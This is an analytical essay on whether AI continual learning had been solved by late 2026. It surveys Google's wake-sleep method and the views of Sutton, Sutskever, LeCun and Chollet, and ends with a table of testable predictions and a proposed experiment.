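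By late November 2026, the public record didn't support Douglas's forecast if "solved" means that a general assistant learns from its work as reliably as an employee does. Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?*, an October opinion article, still described the weights of released models as static. In August, *Coasean economics of agent swarms* found continual learning "entirely explicit", meaning it relied on harnesses and text files.

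A looser definition of "satisfying" would make the forecast partly right. By October, leading models had begun to improve at Epoch AI's board game with practice, and Douglas could reasonably call that progress towards a solution. Companies may also have better methods they haven't disclosed.

Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a method that Google published on 27 October. The method, by Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni, alternates a model between "wake" and "sleep" phases. While awake, the model keeps new information in fast-changing memory. During sleep, it takes no input. Training first activates small unused modules in the network and transfers the recent information to them without overwriting older knowledge. The fast memory is then cleared for reuse. In a second stage, called dreaming, the model combines knowledge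 from different fields to generate practice examples, filters them, and trains on the ones that remain.

The method learned to translate new languages one after another with almost no loss on the earlier ones, while ordinary fine-tuning and in-context methods forgot them. It also did well at recalling information from inputs of up to ten million tokens and at learning facts from documents. Google tested it on mathematics with an open model of 8 billion weights. These tests cover parts of continual learning but don't measure how well the method would learn over a year in a job. According to the article, people still define the training rules and the architecture stays fixed.

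Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago, has set a more demanding standard. He told Transformer that human-level learning requires a system to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it is trying to solve, and add new knowledge without overwriting the old. Google's method addresses the overwriting, and the dreams supply some of the training data, but the method does not show that a model can recognise which events in a working day it should learn from permanently. When an investor asked Behrouz whether his earlier work on nested learning was enough for continual learning, he said that it might be, "but I doubt that".

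The lack of a product doesn't prove that the technical problem is unsolved. Mint's writer guesses that only safety concerns hold companies back. IBM's Gabe Goodhart says in the company's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that customers trust static weights because a system that worked yesterday should work today. Both reasons could delay the release of a working method, but the experiments on forgetting and on changed facts suggest that known methods still have technical weaknesses.

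Some companies already sell a more limited form of weight update. Engram, a start-up whose staff include Jessy Lin, lead author of the sparse-memory study, describes its models as "always training". In Sequoia Capital's interview *Memory and Continual Learning*, Lin says that understanding new and changing contexts has replaced raw intelligence as the main bottleneck, and that the company wants to "bake" these contexts into the weights. Independent tests showing that its customers' models kept improving for months would be good evidence that routine updates are enough. The interview can't establish this, because it is the company's own account of its aims.

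### Sutton and Javed: learning from experience

The best-known critics of language models propose larger changes, but they disagree about what is missing. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed object to separating training from use. Sutton dislikes the term "continual learning" because he thinks all learning is continual. The two founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn from their own experience for as long as they run.

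They base this on what they call the big world hypothesis, which is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. On this view, an agent can only approximate the world and has to keep revising its approximation. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that they consider synthetic training data "a big mistake", which follows from the hypothesis, since data from a simulator can't contain what the simulator leaves out.

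A simple example shows why revision helps. Suppose an agent can store only one number, its estimate of how many parcels will arrive each day. Ten arrive daily for 100 days, then 20 daily for the next 100, and the pattern repeats. The best fixed estimate is 15, which is always wrong by 5, so its average squared error is 25. An agent that moves its estimate halfway towards each day's count is wrong by 10 on the first day after a change, then by 5, then by 2.5, and so on. Its average squared error is about 1.3.

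The example supports continual updating, but it doesn't show where the update has to happen. "Move halfway towards the latest count" is a fixed rule, and a language model with frozen weights could follow it by revising one line in a file. Sutton and Javed could reply that a file works only when somebody already knows what to track. In a big world, the agent would also have to learn new ways of perceiving a situation, which a frozen network can't do. That argument is serious, but it applies more strongly to a robot with a constant stream of sensations than to office work, where text can describe much of what changes.

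Oak Lab aims to build a network of a trillion weights that keeps learning, remains coherent and runs on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. The nearest published result is continual backpropagation, which kept small networks able to learn over thousands of tasks. Sutton says that the ideas behind it make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". His claim goes beyond the experiments, which studied loss of plasticity. In his opinion, language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence.

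### Sutskever: poor generalisation

Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, said in his November 2025 interview with Patel that models' weakness is that they generalise much worse than people. He proposed building a system more like an eager and very able 15-year-old, which would know little about most jobs when released but would learn any of them quickly. In his view, the speed of learning is fundamental, and such a system would become useful by retaining what it learns.

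Ilya Sutskever thinks that the years of relying mainly on scale are over and that the field is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a forum post, emphasises his remark that reinforcement learning yields "a relatively small amount of learning" for the computation it uses. If reinforcement learning already takes as much computation as pretraining, scaling it up tenfold would multiply the total by 5.5, not by about ten as the post infers, because the pretraining half wouldn't grow. A hundredfold increase would still multiply the total by about 50, so the concern about computation still holds.

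Sutskever would not describe his method, so the interview gives outsiders a diagnosis but no alternative they can test. The rapid gains of 2026 don't refute the diagnosis, since a model can become very capable by an inefficient method, but they weaken the suggestion that scaling was about to stop producing gains. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* acknowledges that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

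### LeCun: predicting the world instead of words

Before he left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by ..." He objects to what language models learn to predict, and thinks intelligence requires a world model that predicts the consequences of actions. His start-up, AMI Labs, is working on such models.

His proposal is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). A language model predicts the exact next token, and a comparable video model would have to predict every pixel, including the movement of each leaf behind a passing car. JEPA instead compresses what it sees into a list of numbers and predicts the next list. Training tries to minimise

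‖g(f(x), a) − f(y)‖²

where x is the present scene, y is the next one, a is an action, f compresses a scene and g predicts the result. Developers must also prevent a trivial solution in which f turns every scene into the same numbers, since the prediction would then always be perfect. Once trained, a robot can try out different actions in the model and choose the ones whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

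Meta's V-JEPA 2 showed in 2025 that this can work for simple tasks. Meta trained the model on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then direct robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories to pick up and place objects it had not seen before, with success rates of 65% to 80%. Needing so little robot data suggests that the model learned quickly, but the tasks were short and the million hours of video count as prior experience.

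However, a world model doesn't necessarily learn after release, because its weights can be as frozen as a language model's. LeCun and three colleagues at New York University addressed this in November 2026. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) reports that their world model can adjust while planning when its predictions turn out to be wrong, for example because an object weighs less than usual. This is learning on the spot, but it would last only if the adjustment remained available for later tasks.

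### Chollet: searching for programs

François Chollet considers skill-acquisition efficiency fundamental, as his definition of intelligence implies. In 2024 he said that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". Afifi-Sabet (2026) repeated the remark in October in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. Chollet said this was because leading laboratories had stopped publishing openly and language models had drawn attention away from other research.

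He proposes program synthesis and co-founded the company Ndea to develop it. Given a few examples, a program synthesis system searches for a short program that reproduces them all, then runs that program on the new case. Blind search quickly becomes impossible, because 50 basic operations allow 50¹⁰, or almost 100 million billion, programs of ten steps. If a neural network could reduce the choice at each step to the three most promising operations, only 3¹⁰, or 59,049, would remain. The system could also add successful programs to a library, so that it would keep a skill without changing the network.

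Language models from OpenAI and Anthropic have the leading scores on Chollet's ARC-AGI-3. But Astra often writes small programs to model individual games, which resembles what Chollet recommends. He may therefore be right about what efficient learning requires, even if he was wrong about which kind of system would do it. Getting a language model to write and reuse programs requires a good harness and suitable training, which is a much smaller change than a new architecture.

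### Where the predictions differ

Several of these disagreements lead to different expectations about future tests:

| What to measure | If learning in context and notes is enough | If lessons must reach the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from practice with frozen weights | Rises as models become more capable | Stays small until the method changes |
| Improvement over hundreds of tasks | Continues as the system organises its notes | Levels off as notes accumulate |
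| Mastery of unfamiliar software | Needs fewer simulators over time | Needs a simulator or much real practice for each program |
| Switching to another company's model | The new model reads the old notes and soon catches up | The customer loses months of learning |

The last row follows from Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. A programmer can now start a project with one company's model and finish it with another's. Patel expects that once models improve through use, changing suppliers will be like dismissing an employee with months of experience. Companies could measure the loss by giving a new model the old model's notes and counting how many tasks it must do before it performs as well.

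On the first row, Epoch AI's results so far favour the view that models get better at learning as they become more generally capable. The gain from practice grew between July and October, even though every model's weights stayed fixed during play. These results cover only one game over a few months, and the companies may have trained the newer models specifically to keep better notes. Such training would still use existing methods, so it would count against the need for a new one, but it might not help in work where good notes are harder to write.

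In a more decisive experiment, researchers would run successive models through the same long sequence of tasks in one unchanged harness and compare their normalised gains. They would then repeat the sequence with the best model, updating its weights after each task. If the updates added little even after hundreds of tasks, Patel's conclusion would look wrong for that kind of work. If updates made with adapters or self-distillation produced a large additional gain, he would be right about the weights, and Lambert would be wrong that scaling today's systems is enough. If both versions failed while a system like Oak Lab's kept improving, that would be the first good evidence that the learning rule has to change.
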